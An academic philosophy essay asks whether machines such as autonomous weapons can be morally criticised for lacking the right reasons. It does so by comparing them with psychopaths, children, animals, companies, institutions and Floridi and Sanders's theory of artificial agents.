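People decide what sort of machine to build, whereas nobody decided that moles should be unable to see. This makes the kind standard easy to manipulate for artefacts. Track bicycles, which cyclists race on banked circuits, have no brakes. They are not defective track bicycles, because a rider who braked suddenly on a crowded track could cause a crash. But the same bicycle is dangerous on a busy street, even if it is a perfect example of its kind. If meeting the kind standard were enough, a manufacturer could avoid criticism by describing its products more narrowly, for example by selling a smoke alarm that doesn't work in the dark as a "daytime smoke alarm".

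Millikan's account makes this trick a little harder. If the factory copied the alarm from models that people kept buying because they worked at night, then working at night is arguably part of the new alarm's function too, regardless of the label on the box. But a completely new weapon gets its function from the purposes of its designers, who can leave out whatever they like.

For this reason, being a good example of its kind can't excuse the people who chose that kind of machine or gave it the job. It does not follow that the machine is at fault. The track bicycle has done nothing wrong by having no brakes in the street, although someone deliberately built it without them. The builder could have fitted brakes, whereas Purves and colleagues think that no designer could make a machine that acts for reasons. On their view, designers can still choose whether to build an autonomous weapon.

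### Whether a machine with reasons would still be a machine

The comparison owes some of its appeal to the word "bicycle", which implies two wheels, so asking for four would seem to be asking for a different sort of vehicle. The word "machine" doesn't rule out acting for reasons. Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that we could in principle build something that acts for moral reasons. If she is right, it would still be a machine. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within the rigid limits of objectives that people programmed in advance. Their claim is about present systems, so it doesn't show that machines could never act for reasons.

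A missing feature can be a mere lack rather than a defect, even when the thing could have had it and remained the same kind of thing. Many children learn to ride on bicycles with stabilisers, small extra wheels on either side of the back wheel. These have four wheels, and people still call them bicycles. A bicycle without stabilisers is not defective, even though someone could easily have fitted them.

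But what a kind of thing needs in order not to be defective can change. A car without seat belts was not defective in the 1930s, but a new car without them would be today. If engineers learned to build legal programs that could act for moral reasons, and courts came to rely on that ability, a program without it might count as defective. The comparison is therefore safest if Purves and colleagues are right that machines can't act for reasons. If Arandjelović is right that they can, lacking the ability could one day be a real defect in some machines, though we might blame the manufacturer rather than the machine, as we would for a car's missing seat belt.

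## Cases that separate acting on reasons from being responsible

The bicycle comparison assumes that moral standards don't apply to machines, but it doesn't explain what they do apply to. The restriction principle limits moral judgement to things that can act on reasons or that we can hold responsible. This wording covers two different principles. The reasons version requires that the thing we judge can act on reasons, while the responsibility version requires that we can properly hold it responsible for what it does.

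To choose between the two versions, we need cases where something acts on reasons but isn't responsible, or is responsible but doesn't act on reasons. An ordinary adult does both and a kettle does neither, so they don't help. Psychopaths, small children and animals may act on reasons without being responsible, and companies may seem to be responsible without having reasons of their own. The choice could matter for future machines. If a weapon acted on reasons but couldn't answer for its actions, only the reasons version would let us criticise its motives.

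### Resenting people and managing them

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains holding people responsible in terms of our feelings about how they treat us. A man who treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her may hurt her as much as one who does it out of contempt, but she will resent only the second man. Strawson called the outlook behind such feelings the participant attitude. He contrasted it with the objective attitude, in which we predict, manage or control others, as Delon (2024) puts it in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*.

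The man may have an excuse, such as having been pushed, in which case he is still someone she could resent on another day. Or she may be dealing with someone from whom she can't expect proper regard at all, such as a three-year-old or a person with severe delusions. She will then try to keep her hands out of their way, and perhaps to teach or treat them. But managing someone doesn't prove that they aren't responsible, because, as Strawson noticed, we can also take the objective attitude to normal people, as a relief from the strain of being involved with them.

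The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes hypothetical military robots that correct themselves when people blame them, and argues that such robots could deserve the blame. But if an officer's anger works only as an error signal, she is managing the robot rather than holding it responsible.

Gary Watson pointed out that to resent someone is also to demand something of them, and that it is odd to make a demand of someone who can't understand it. Delon explains that this has an awkward consequence for cases like Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and seemed to have no regard for anybody. If Harris was too heartless to understand what people demanded of him, his heartlessness exempts him from resentment, and being extremely evil becomes an excuse. Michael McKenna replies that Harris understood other people's values and rejected them.

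### What psychopaths understand

Psychologists usually describe psychopaths as callous and lacking in empathy, but not as confused or deluded. A psychopath can plan, bargain and lie to get what he wants, so he acts on reasons of some kind. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* divides responsiveness to reasons into the ability to recognise that something counts for or against an action and the ability to act accordingly. The disagreement among philosophers is mostly about whether psychopaths can recognise moral reasons.

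*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes the source of much of the evidence, a test that psychologists first used on children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. When James Blair gave the test to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths in the 1990s, they didn't reliably make this distinction. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths see hurting people as no different from parking on a double yellow line, since both are only against the rules. If so, psychopaths don't understand moral demands and don't deserve blame for ignoring them.

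Oddly, the prisoners tended to say that everything on the list was wrong even if the authorities allowed it, rather than that hurting people would then be fine. Blair suspected they wanted to look reformed in the hope of early release. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this temptation by telling participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asking which ones. Psychopaths then did as well as the other participants.

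Levy doubts that this shows moral knowledge. Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked what most people would consider wrong, and an anthropologist can answer that question about a society whose morality she rejects. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, which suggests participants could work out the pattern without sharing the judgements. But a psychopath who can tell what others consider wrong knows enough to avoid doing it, and some philosophers think this ability is sufficient for some blame.

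Shoemaker (2011), in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that the distinction behind the test can't settle whether psychopaths are responsible. Levy also denies that the test is one for morality as such. Boxers can permit each other to throw punches, so some moral rules depend on permission.

Levy would excuse psychopaths from most blame even if they knew what morality requires. He thinks they have difficulty imagining themselves in the past and the future, and therefore don't understand what a person is or why persons are valuable. On his view, a psychopath who kills a man intends, at worst, the sort of harm the rest of us would intend in killing an animal. This is hard to reconcile with some things a psychopath might do, such as swindling a widow by persuading her to invest for her old age, which relies on her caring about a future she can picture.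 Levy could answer that the swindler uses her concern for her future without seeing why it matters.

Psychopaths may not be so different from other people. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* reviews 66 studies with 5,711 participants and finds little evidence that psychopaths have a different capacity for empathy. About 89 per cent of the 1,672 reported effects were not statistically significant. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either whether they found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest, however, that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen attacks the science of psychopathy and its use in court.

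The psychopath that philosophers describe, who has no grasp of moral reasons, may be rare or even imaginary. He can still serve as a test case, because a principle about who is open to moral judgement should have sensible implications for him too.

### Cruel but not fully to blame

Many people would call a psychopath who torments a flatmate for fun cruel, yet hesitate to blame him fully. These reactions are consistent if there is more than one kind of responsibility. In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Watson separates attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it shows what he cares about and what ends he has adopted, so we can call him brave or cowardly for it. He is accountable for it if other people may also demand better of him and resent him when he fails. The psychopath's action shows a cruel character, but perhaps nobody can fairly demand that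 he respond to a consideration he cannot see.

Shoemaker adds answerability, which applies when we can sensibly ask someone to justify a decision. Delon notes that Shoemaker connects the three kinds of responsibility with a person's character, judgement and regard for others. We may despise a miser's character, ask a doctor to defend her choice of drug, and resent a friend who ignores us. The psychopath could explain why he chose his victim and why he waited until dark, but he may be unable to show the regard for others that accountability requires.

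These distinctions create a problem for the responsibility version of the principle. If "responsible" means accountable, the principle implies that we can't call the psychopath cruel, which seems wrong. If it means only that his actions are attributable to him, we can call him cruel, but the principle has very little content, because it amounts to the claim that we can judge someone's character only if his actions reveal a character.

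The reasons version can allow the criticism only if it counts reasons of any kind. If it required an ability to act on moral reasons, it would rule out criticizing him, as it would with the sociopathic soldier.

### Whether the psychopath is like a bicycle without brakes

Opponents of the category-mistake reply can argue that the psychopath can't act for moral reasons either, yet we call him morally deficient, so we can say the same of the machine. Defenders can answer that whether something is deficient depends on what kind of thing it is. Human beings normally learn to see other people's pain as a reason, so the psychopath lacks something he ought to have, as a blind man does. On this view, the machine isn't deficient, because this ability isn't one that machines ought to have.

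This explains why the psychopath is deficient but not why his deficiency is a moral one. A colour-blind man also lacks something humans normally have, and nobody thinks he is a worse person for it. Philippa Foot could reply that moral defects are defects of the will, and that the psychopath's will is defective, but then the fact that he is human would only partly explain why his deficiency is moral.

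We can test the explanation by imagining intelligent visitors from another planet, none of whom has ever regarded pain as a reason to stop. They know that people suffer when cut open, discuss whether this matters, decide that it doesn't, and hunt us for sport. None is a defective member of its species. If we would still call their hunting cruel, being human isn't what makes the psychopath cruel. We probably call him cruel because he knows what he is doing to his victims and does it anyway.

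The category-mistake reply still holds after this change, because a machine without beliefs doesn't know what it is doing to anybody. The bicycle comparison is weaker. Suppose someone built a machine with beliefs and goals that knew its victims suffered and gave their suffering no weight. It might be a perfect example of its kind, so the comparison would treat its indifference as a mere lack, even though the machine would closely resemble the visitors. Some people will see the visitors as dangerous but not wicked, like very clever wolves, and they can keep the comparison. Everyone else would do better to base the reply on what present machines can't do than on what kind of thing they are.

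### Small children

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it, though a parent who should have been watching may be. The child may still have had a reason for picking up the plate, such as wanting to see the picture on it.

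Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only because other children will then play with him. If refusing to share earned him more playtime, he would refuse. He acts on a reason, but it would be hard to call him generous. His case shows that acting on reasons isn't enough to make something open to moral judgement. This is compatible with the reasons version, which says only that acting on reasons is necessary.

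Long before children are fully responsible, parents tell them that it was mean to snatch a toy. Strawson described our treatment of children as a compromise between the objective and the participant attitude, constantly shifting towards the participant attitude. Delon adds that the standards we apply to children depend partly on what they are starting to become. This may explain why we scold a toddler but only train a puppy, which will never become more responsible.

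Semler rejects the suggestion that "that was mean" is a teaching device and not a real judgement, because we say such things about children who can't hear us and about psychopaths whom no teaching would improve. Her argument is convincing for a twelve-year-old who bullies a classmate, but less convincing for a toddler, since people also call dogs naughty when the dogs can't hear them, without meaning much by it.

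### Elephants and dogs

An elephant named Grace once tried to help Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family, by getting her to her feet and gently pushing her to make her walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace called out loudly, tried to lift her, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell. Rowlands argues in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (2012) that nothing in the idea of a moral reason rules out Grace having acted on one.

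Rowlands reserves the term "moral agent" for things that are responsible for what they do. A moral *subject* is something that moral considerations sometimes move to act. He thinks some animals are moral subjects but not moral agents. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he says he is not asking anyone to bring back the medieval practice of putting animals on trial.

Rowlands's argument is about emotions. Suppose Smith is indignant because Jones snubbed him. His indignation is mistaken if Jones did no such thing, and misplaced if she did but was entitled to. So it is appropriate only if Jones was wrong to snub him, whether or not Smith ever explicitly thinks so. Rowlands calls an emotion morally laden if whether it is appropriate depends on the truth of a moral claim in this way. Grace's distress could be morally laden because it is appropriate only if Eleanor's suffering is bad, even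 if Grace can't think "this is bad".

Rowlands also distinguishes having a motive from being open to praise or blame for it. He imagines that his wife has hypnotised him to feel an irresistible urge to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The urge is a real motive, but he deserves no praise for mopping.

Followers of Kant will object that moral motives are a special case. Christine Korsgaard, whom Rowlands quotes, says that an animal is aware of something as frightening, while a rational being is also aware of being afraid and can ask whether to act on the fear. Grace cannot ask whether to act on her distress, so on this view she has no control over how it moves her. Rowlands answers that thinking about a motive doesn't automatically give anyone control over it. If our motives can move us without our control, so can our thoughts about them, and adding further thoughts only repeats the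 problem.

Delon poses a dilemma for Rowlands. According to one well-known theory of responsibility, which Arpaly holds, people deserve praise when their actions express concern for what matters morally, even if they haven't reflected on it. If Grace has such concern, she deserves praise, and orcas that torment seals may deserve blame. If she doesn't, Rowlands is using "moral reason" in a very thin sense. Arpaly thinks a dog can't respond to moral reasons, though it may occasionally come close.

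In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that the animals Rowlands describes respond to moral reasons without acting *for* them, and that Rowlands is wrong to deny that animals can be responsible. In *Animal Morality*, Schrynemakers (2022) defends a position closer to Rowlands's. She thinks animals have some control over their behaviour because they unconsciously select among their motives, but lack the self-reflection and understanding that full responsibility requires.

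Rowlands tries to support his distinction with a human case, which Delon discusses. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted, tortured and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Rowlands thinks that the boys were too young to be responsible but that their motives were plainly evil. Delon replies that the courts did convict them, and that someone who denies they were responsible might regard their motives as pathological rather than immoral. The second point seems weak, because people who decide the boys were too young to blame don't usually stop calling them cruel.

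In the end Delon is inclined to accept that we can appraise an animal's character without holding the animal accountable. This view is enough to refute the responsibility version as a claim about every moral judgement. It gives little support to the right-reasons objection, because Grace has feelings about Eleanor, while the machine Purves and colleagues describe has no feelings about anyone.

### Companies

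Rowlands thinks that something can act on reasons without being responsible, but not the reverse. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Can Animals Be Moral?* quotes him as saying that all moral agents are moral subjects. Companies might seem to be an exception, because courts fine them and customers resent them, yet a company has no feelings and, one might think, no reasons apart from those of its staff.

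Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organised groups can have reasons of their own. Suppose the three directors of a company will recall a heater if it can overheat and overheating could start a fire. One director believes both things, another believes only the first, and the third believes only the second. If the board settles every question by majority vote, it will accept each condition by two votes to one, but reject the recall that follows from them, also by two to one.

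List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it settles each question by the members' votes on that question and treats all members and all questions alike. A board may therefore have to overrule a majority of its members on some question to keep its views consistent. It could recall the heater on the basis of its votes on the two conditions, even though most of the directors would have voted against a recall. The board would then be acting on two reasons, though only one director accepts both.

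List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and has enough control to choose between them. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts didn't find any individual seriously enough at fault to be held responsible for the disaster. If List and Pettit are right, the company itself could be held responsible. It would also make sense to ask what motive an office full of clerks had, although Robillard's comparison between weapons and offices suggested that this was an odd question.

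Companies are not a counterexample to the reasons version, whether or not the sceptic is right that only people have reasons. On the sceptic's view, fining a company is a way of making its owners pay, as the shop might make a parent pay for a broken plate. But someone can owe compensation without being open to moral criticism, so the fine doesn't show that the company is morally responsible without acting on reasons.

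Companies are relevant to the question about machines because they seem to show that something without feelings or a brain of its own can act on reasons. Gudmunsen (2023) observes in *Artificial Moral Agency* that philosophers often identify a group's beliefs and aims by the part they play in its behaviour, and thinks we can do the same for artificial systems. But the heater company's directors know what it is like to be burned. A company may be able to understand the danger only because the people in it do, and a machine has no people in it.

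### Semler on wrongdoing without responsibility

Such cases suggest two kinds of agent, which Semler names. A *deontic moral agent* can do wrong, and a *responsible moral agent* can also be held accountable for it.

Besides acting intentionally, a deontic agent needs moral concepts. Semler suggests testing for concepts by seeing whether someone can recombine them. A person who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, a child who has the concept of wrongness should be able to apply it to lying as well as to hitting.

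To be responsible, an agent must also be able to see the relevant features of a situation as moral reasons and change its behavior because of them. It has to understand why an action is wrong and how different moral reasons are connected.

On one plausible description, psychopaths know which actions are wrong but don't properly appreciate why, so Semler counts them as deontic agents only. She also uses the example of Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a cognitive impairment who unintentionally kills animals and finally a woman. He knows to some extent that he has done something wrong, but he is an awkward example because Semler requires intentional action.

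Semler argues for separating the two kinds of agent using the case of Kanav, who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog. She thinks he isn't responsible for the theft but still did something wrong. If ordinary people can do wrong without being responsible, she argues, there can also be agents who are never responsible for the wrong they do. She considers the reply that only agents who are responsible in general can do wrong, even if they aren't responsible on a particular occasion. This seems implausible to her because it makes wrongdoing depend on a more sophisticated ability that the agent isn't using at the time.

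The inference is not safe, however. People sometimes say words without meaning them, but it doesn't follow that something could speak a language without ever being able to mean anything. A parrot, for example, can't speak a language. It is also unclear whether Kanav did wrong. If the threat was serious enough, taking the dog may have been justified, in which case he needs no excuse. Semler's other cases support her better. If a psychopath stabs a stranger, it would be very strange to say he did nothing wrong, whether or not we blame him.

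Someone might answer that children and psychopaths are just less responsible. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees but thinks being open to judgements of right and wrong does not. A child may be partly to blame for a punch, but it makes no sense to say that the punch is partly the sort of thing that can be wrong. The example shows that the two ideas differ, but not that an agent with no responsibility could do wrong, since a critic can say that any degree of responsibility above zero makes wrongdoing possible.

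Semler says that Huckleberry Finn, whom Arpaly praises for helping Jim, responds to moral reasons but doesn't yet understand morality well enough to deserve praise. Readers who admire Huck may think that Semler demands too much moral understanding.

Gudmunsen rejects the category of agents who can do wrong but aren't responsible. He thinks that a moral agent, as people normally use the term, must both respond to moral reasons and be generally responsible for its actions. This disagreement is partly about how to use the term "moral agent". But whether a bullying twelve-year-old has done something wrong is a moral question, and Semler seems to be right about it.

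If she is, the responsibility version is false of wrongdoing as well as of cruelty. It remains true of blame, because to blame someone is more or less to hold him responsible. But one can make the right-reasons objection without blaming the machine, since the objection is to killings that aren't done for the right reasons. A defender of the category-mistake reply should therefore rely on the reasons version. The table below uses "accountable" in Watson's sense.

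| Case | Acts on reasons? | Accountable? | Moral judgement that seems apt | Reasons version | Responsibility version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath with no grasp of moral reasons | Yes, but not moral ones | Doubtful | He is cruel and does wrong | Fits, if reasons of any kind count | Fails, if he is not accountable |
| Toddler who shares toys to get playmates | Yes, but not moral ones | No | Probably none | Fits, but acting on reasons is not enough | Fits |
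| Ten-year-old who plans a cruel act | Yes | Partly, or not at all | The motive is cruel and the act wrong | Fits | Fails, if the child is not accountable at all |
| Elephant that helps out of concern | Yes, though perhaps not moral ones | Probably not | The motive may be good | Fits | Fails, if the motive is morally good |
| Organised company | Yes, if groups have reasons of their own | Yes, on the same condition | It does wrong and deserves blame | Fits; if groups have no reasons, we should judge the people | Fits |
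| Machine without beliefs | No | No | Disputed | Excludes moral criticism of the machine | Excludes moral criticism of the machine |

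## Whether moral judgement should stop at agents

A machine without beliefs meets neither version's condition for moral criticism, so anyone who accepts either version of the restriction principle must give up all moral criticism of the machine itself. But people morally criticise many things that have no beliefs, calling a tax law unfair, a prison system cruel or a famine evil. If such judgements make sense, the restriction principle doesn't hold for every moral judgement, and defenders of the right-reasons objection could hope that "morally deficient" can also apply to things that aren't agents.

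### Véliz and Johnson on machines as agents

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) would reserve the language of moral decisions for moral agents. She complains that writers use it for machines even when they don't believe it applies. Sparrow, for instance, denied that autonomous weapons are responsible for what they do, but wrote that they can choose their own targets. Véliz quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring other human concepts in with them. Someone who agrees that a weapon "chooses" its victims will soon wonder about its motives. This fairly describes how the right-reasons objection starts.

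Véliz's argument that algorithms are not moral agents begins with the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people and behave like them but feel nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends without compassion or guilt. Suppose a woman asks one to get off her foot because it hurts, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks algorithms resemble such zombies in a limited range of tasks. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, and the shopper's aching arms are not a reason for it to help. Nothing matters to the robot, and she thinks a being to which nothing matters cannot act for moral reasons.

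Véliz thinks moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She doesn't think sentience is sufficient, because in her view psychopaths are sentient but not full moral agents. Semler, by contrast, thinks a moral agent need not be conscious. The category-mistake reply doesn't depend on which of them is right, because if a machine has no beliefs at all, it cannot act for reasons on either view.

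Véliz also has the practical worry that if people come to regard algorithms as moral agents, those who designed, commissioned and supervised the algorithms may escape blame. She describes programs that find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by searching poor postcodes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Blaming the program and not the college would be a mistake. But this is a reason not to blame programs, and it doesn't rule out every moral criticism of them. Someone who calls this program predatory will probably then ask who paid for it. In her own conclusion, Véliz writes that algorithms "make moral decisions as human beings would", which suggests how hard it is to follow her advice about language.

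Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), also denies that computers are moral agents, but on different grounds. She sets out five conditions for an action:

1. There is an agent with mental states, one of which is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the movement.
4. The movement has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

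Johnson thinks computers can meet all the conditions for moral agency except the one about mental states. Even if we called some of a computer's internal states mental, she thinks it would still lack the kind of intention that comes from an agent's freedom. She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and the same chance to shoot her, but only John forms the intention and shoots. Johnson explains the difference by their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. She also says we can't know whether an unpredictable computer is free in the way people are. This gives her little basis for concluding that computers can *never* be moral agents, though the simpler point about mental states is enough to rule out the machines that Purves and colleagues describe.

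However, Johnson thinks morality extends beyond agents, and she calls it a mistake to suppose that it applies only to the people who use computers. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldier who buried the mine meant to kill that child. But people built the mine to explode under any sufficient weight and put it where it was, which makes it different from a loose rock on a hillside. She calls such artefacts moral entities and wants us to evaluate the mine as well as its designer and user. Brey takes a similar middle position when he calls artefacts "moral factors".

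The mine cannot tell a child from a soldier, and it stays armed after the war has ended. These are serious moral complaints against the mine itself, and neither assumes that it had any reasons. An engineer could also do something about them, for example by adding a timer that disarms the mine after a month. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that no engineer could answer, so their complaint must be different.

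### Hayek's moral stone and Rawls's institutions

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that the word "just" doesn't apply to the incomes a market produces. He calls "social justice" nonsense rather than an error, like "a moral stone". In a market nobody decides what nurses or footballers will earn. Their incomes result from the choices of millions of people who mostly know nothing about one another. Hayek compares this to a game of skill and luck. We can forbid the players to cheat, but we can't prevent one of them from stumbling, and he sees "no sense in calling the outcome either just or unjust". He suspects that people who call market incomes unjust are imagining a mind behind the market that handed them out.

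This looks like the category-mistake reply applied to economics, but Hayek rules out fewer moral judgements than his example of the stone suggests. He allows that a state of affairs nobody can change may be good or bad, though not just or unjust. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84* explains that he is also willing to call an allocation just or unjust if an identifiable agent, such as a planner, deliberately chose it.

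By that test, a program that allocates hospital beds is unlike a market, because a hospital board decided to use it and can switch it off. If the program favours patients from rich neighbourhoods, Hayek can call the allocation unjust, although he would trace the injustice to the board. The case is less clear if the program learned its ranking from thousands of doctors' past decisions, so that nobody chose to favour the rich. Even then, once the board knows about the pattern, it chooses whether to keep the program.

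John Rawls agrees with Hayek about nature. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he says that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust. It is simply a fact that some people are born with a gift for mathematics and others with a serious illness, but institutions can deal with such facts justly or unjustly. If a country educated only the children whose parents could pay, a gifted child of poor parents might never learn to read. Rawls would call that arrangement unjust, but not the fact that the child was born gifted or poor.

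Rawls defines an institution as a public system of rules that sets out positions, rights and duties. A system of rules has no beliefs and does not act on reasons. Yet a school system can be unjust even if every teacher in it is kind and every official follows the rules honestly. List and Pettit think an organised group can have reasons of its own, but we don't need their theory to call the school system unjust.

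A defender of the restriction principle might say that "this law is unjust" is only a short way of criticising the people who made the law or keep it in force. Suppose that a pension scheme from 1910 pays widows but not widowers. The people who designed it meant well, and few married women then earned enough for their husbands to depend on them. Today the scheme leaves some widowers destitute, and we would call it unjust without blaming its designers. We might criticise the ministers who have kept it, but only because the scheme is unfair to widowers. We have to judge the scheme before we can judge the ministers, so calling it unjust can't just be a way of criticising them.

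Hayek would reply that people maintain the scheme, so it is not like a stone. Rawls would agree, since he stresses that social arrangements are within human control. In the preface to his second volume, Hayek wrote that his differences with Rawls seemed more verbal than substantial. Both think justice concerns things people can change, and neither requires the thing we call unjust to have reasons of its own.

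A weapon's program could be unjust in the same way, for example if it treated every man of a certain age in a village as a fighter. But like Robillard's comparison with institutions, this doesn't help anyone criticise a weapon that always attacks the right target.

### Floridi and Sanders on morality without minds

A more radical way to extend moral judgement is to count some machines as moral agents even though they have no minds. Floridi and Sanders (2004) do this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, starting from how we describe the machine. They use the term "level of abstraction" for the set of features an observer takes into account. A buyer and a mechanic, for example, may describe the same used car at different levels. The buyer may ask how many owners it has had and whether it has an alarm, while the mechanic looks at the engine and the paint.

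Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. An agent is a *moral* agent if it can cause moral good or evil. The definition does not require beliefs, feelings or free will.

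One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each contains coloured beads for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, she takes away a bead for each move it made. If it draws, she doubles those beads, and if it wins, she quadruples them. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

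Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make moves of its own, but doesn't see it learn. At this level, Menace is not adaptable and so not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at this level it is an agent. But someone who can also see the boxes and the operator's instructions will notice that the beads change according to a fixed rule. The apparent change in the rules of play was only a change in the number of beads, so at this level Menace is again not an agent.

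Floridi and Sanders propose using a threshold to decide whether an agent is good or evil. We choose a formula that turns the features we observe into a number, and people use their moral judgement to set a limit, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if the number always stays within the tolerance, and morally evil otherwise.

We can try this on an email filter that learns what its user wants to read. The formula might be the percentage of messages it handles wrongly each week, and the user might tolerate up to 2 per cent. In the first week she receives 500 messages, and the filter blocks four that she wanted and lets through three pieces of junk. That is an error rate of 1.4 per cent, so the filter is so far a morally good agent. In the second week it makes 15 mistakes in another 500 messages, or 3 per cent, and this one week over the limit is enough to make it morally evil.

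Floridi and Sanders call an agent *accountable* for good or evil if it is the source of it, but *responsible* only if it also had the right mental states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, although he had tried hard to avoid killing him. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber is the source of something good, although the dog is playing a game. Floridi and Sanders don't suggest that the user should be angry with the filter. If a machine causes evil, we may modify, isolate or delete it, but they say that this no more punishes the machine than building higher banks punishes a river that has flooded.

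Their main argument for counting machines as moral agents uses two imaginary carers in a hospital. Both take in information about a patient, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. One kills a patient and the other cures a patient. One is human and the other is a machine, but we are watching through a camera and can't tell which is which. If the human is a moral agent, they argue, the machine must be one too.

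This argument depends heavily on what the camera leaves out. From the same pictures, we couldn't tell whether the patient's death was a murder, a mistake or a mercy killing she had begged for, and nobody would conclude that these are morally the same. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction are better than others for a given purpose, and that theirs suits questions about what caused the harm. But then we need a reason to think that questions about moral agency are of this kind.

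*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* answers them by separating the user's view of a program from the designer's. If a table that the program cannot modify controls its behaviour, anyone who takes the designer's view can distinguish the program from a human agent. According to the paper, such a program is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Its argument also shows that, under the original theory, the email filter is an agent to a customer who can't read its code but may stop being one if the company publishes the code. This is a odd result, because it is hard to believe that publishing code could change whether a product does evil.

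Véliz rejects the distinction between accountability and responsibility. She argues that morality is about evaluation, so if we can identify something as a moral agent, we must also be able to evaluate it as responsible. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* similarly holds that whatever is subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. But a twelve-year-old bully can do something wrong even if he is too young for full responsibility, and Semler's two types of agent allow for this. So Floridi and Sanders are right that we can morally evaluate someone's conduct without holding him responsible. But they are wrong to treat the email filter as another such case, because the filter, unlike Semler's bully, doesn't act intentionally or know what "wrong" means.

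In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2024) defends a weaker kind of agency for machines. She calls agency without responsibility the central mark of AI systems, and thinks that some of them could be moral agents in a functional sense, because they process morally relevant information and apply a moral norm to it. Her example is a chatbot that recognises a user's mental crisis and offers help. However, she says that if human beings died out while the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret what appeared on its screen, whereas the last human being would still have been one. This makes the chatbot's moral agency rather like a signpost's ability to point to London, which also depends on people who can read it. We can criticise a signpost for pointing the wrong way, but not for being indifferent to travellers.

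Even if Floridi and Sanders were right, their account would give Purves and colleagues little support. Suppose we measure an autonomous weapon by the percentage of its attacks that hit people it should have spared. The weapon in the right-reasons objection always attacks the right target, so it always scores zero and the threshold test counts it as a morally *good* agent. Purves and colleagues could propose adding the weapon's reasons to the formula, but Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave out mental states, which is how they can count machines as moral agents.

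### Judging everything by its consequences

Consequentialists believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Global Consequentialism*, and Shelly Kagan, in *Evaluative Focal Points* (both 2000), extend this moral test to everything that can have consequences. On their view, we can ask directly which motives, rules and institutions are best, without deriving the answer from a theory of right acts. We can even ask this about climates and eye colours. If mild winters save lives, for example, they make for a better climate than harsh ones.

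An act and its motive can be judged differently. Derek Parfit imagined a mother, Clare, who can either give her own child a small benefit or give a stranger a much larger one. She loves her child and helps him. Her love may be the best motive for her to have, since parents who love their children do a great deal of good over the years, even though here it leads her to act wrongly. A global consequentialist can therefore say that an act is wrong although its motive is the right one, or that a killing is right although the killer's motive is terrible. Defenders of the right-reasons objection need to resist the second verdict, since they think a bad motive makes the killing itself flawed.

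Bart Streumer argues in *Can Consequentialism Cover Everything?* (2003) that "ought" makes no sense when applied to things that cannot respond to reasons. A farmer who hears that she ought to plant trees can consider why and then plant them, but the climate cannot consider why it ought to be milder. Streumer would therefore limit consequentialism to what agents can bring about. He also has doubts about cases like Clare's, because the theory seems to tell her both to love her child and to do something that no one who loved a child in that way would do. Campbell Brown replied in 2005 that this is a problem only if anyone who ought to do each of two things also ought to do both together, which a consequentialist can deny.

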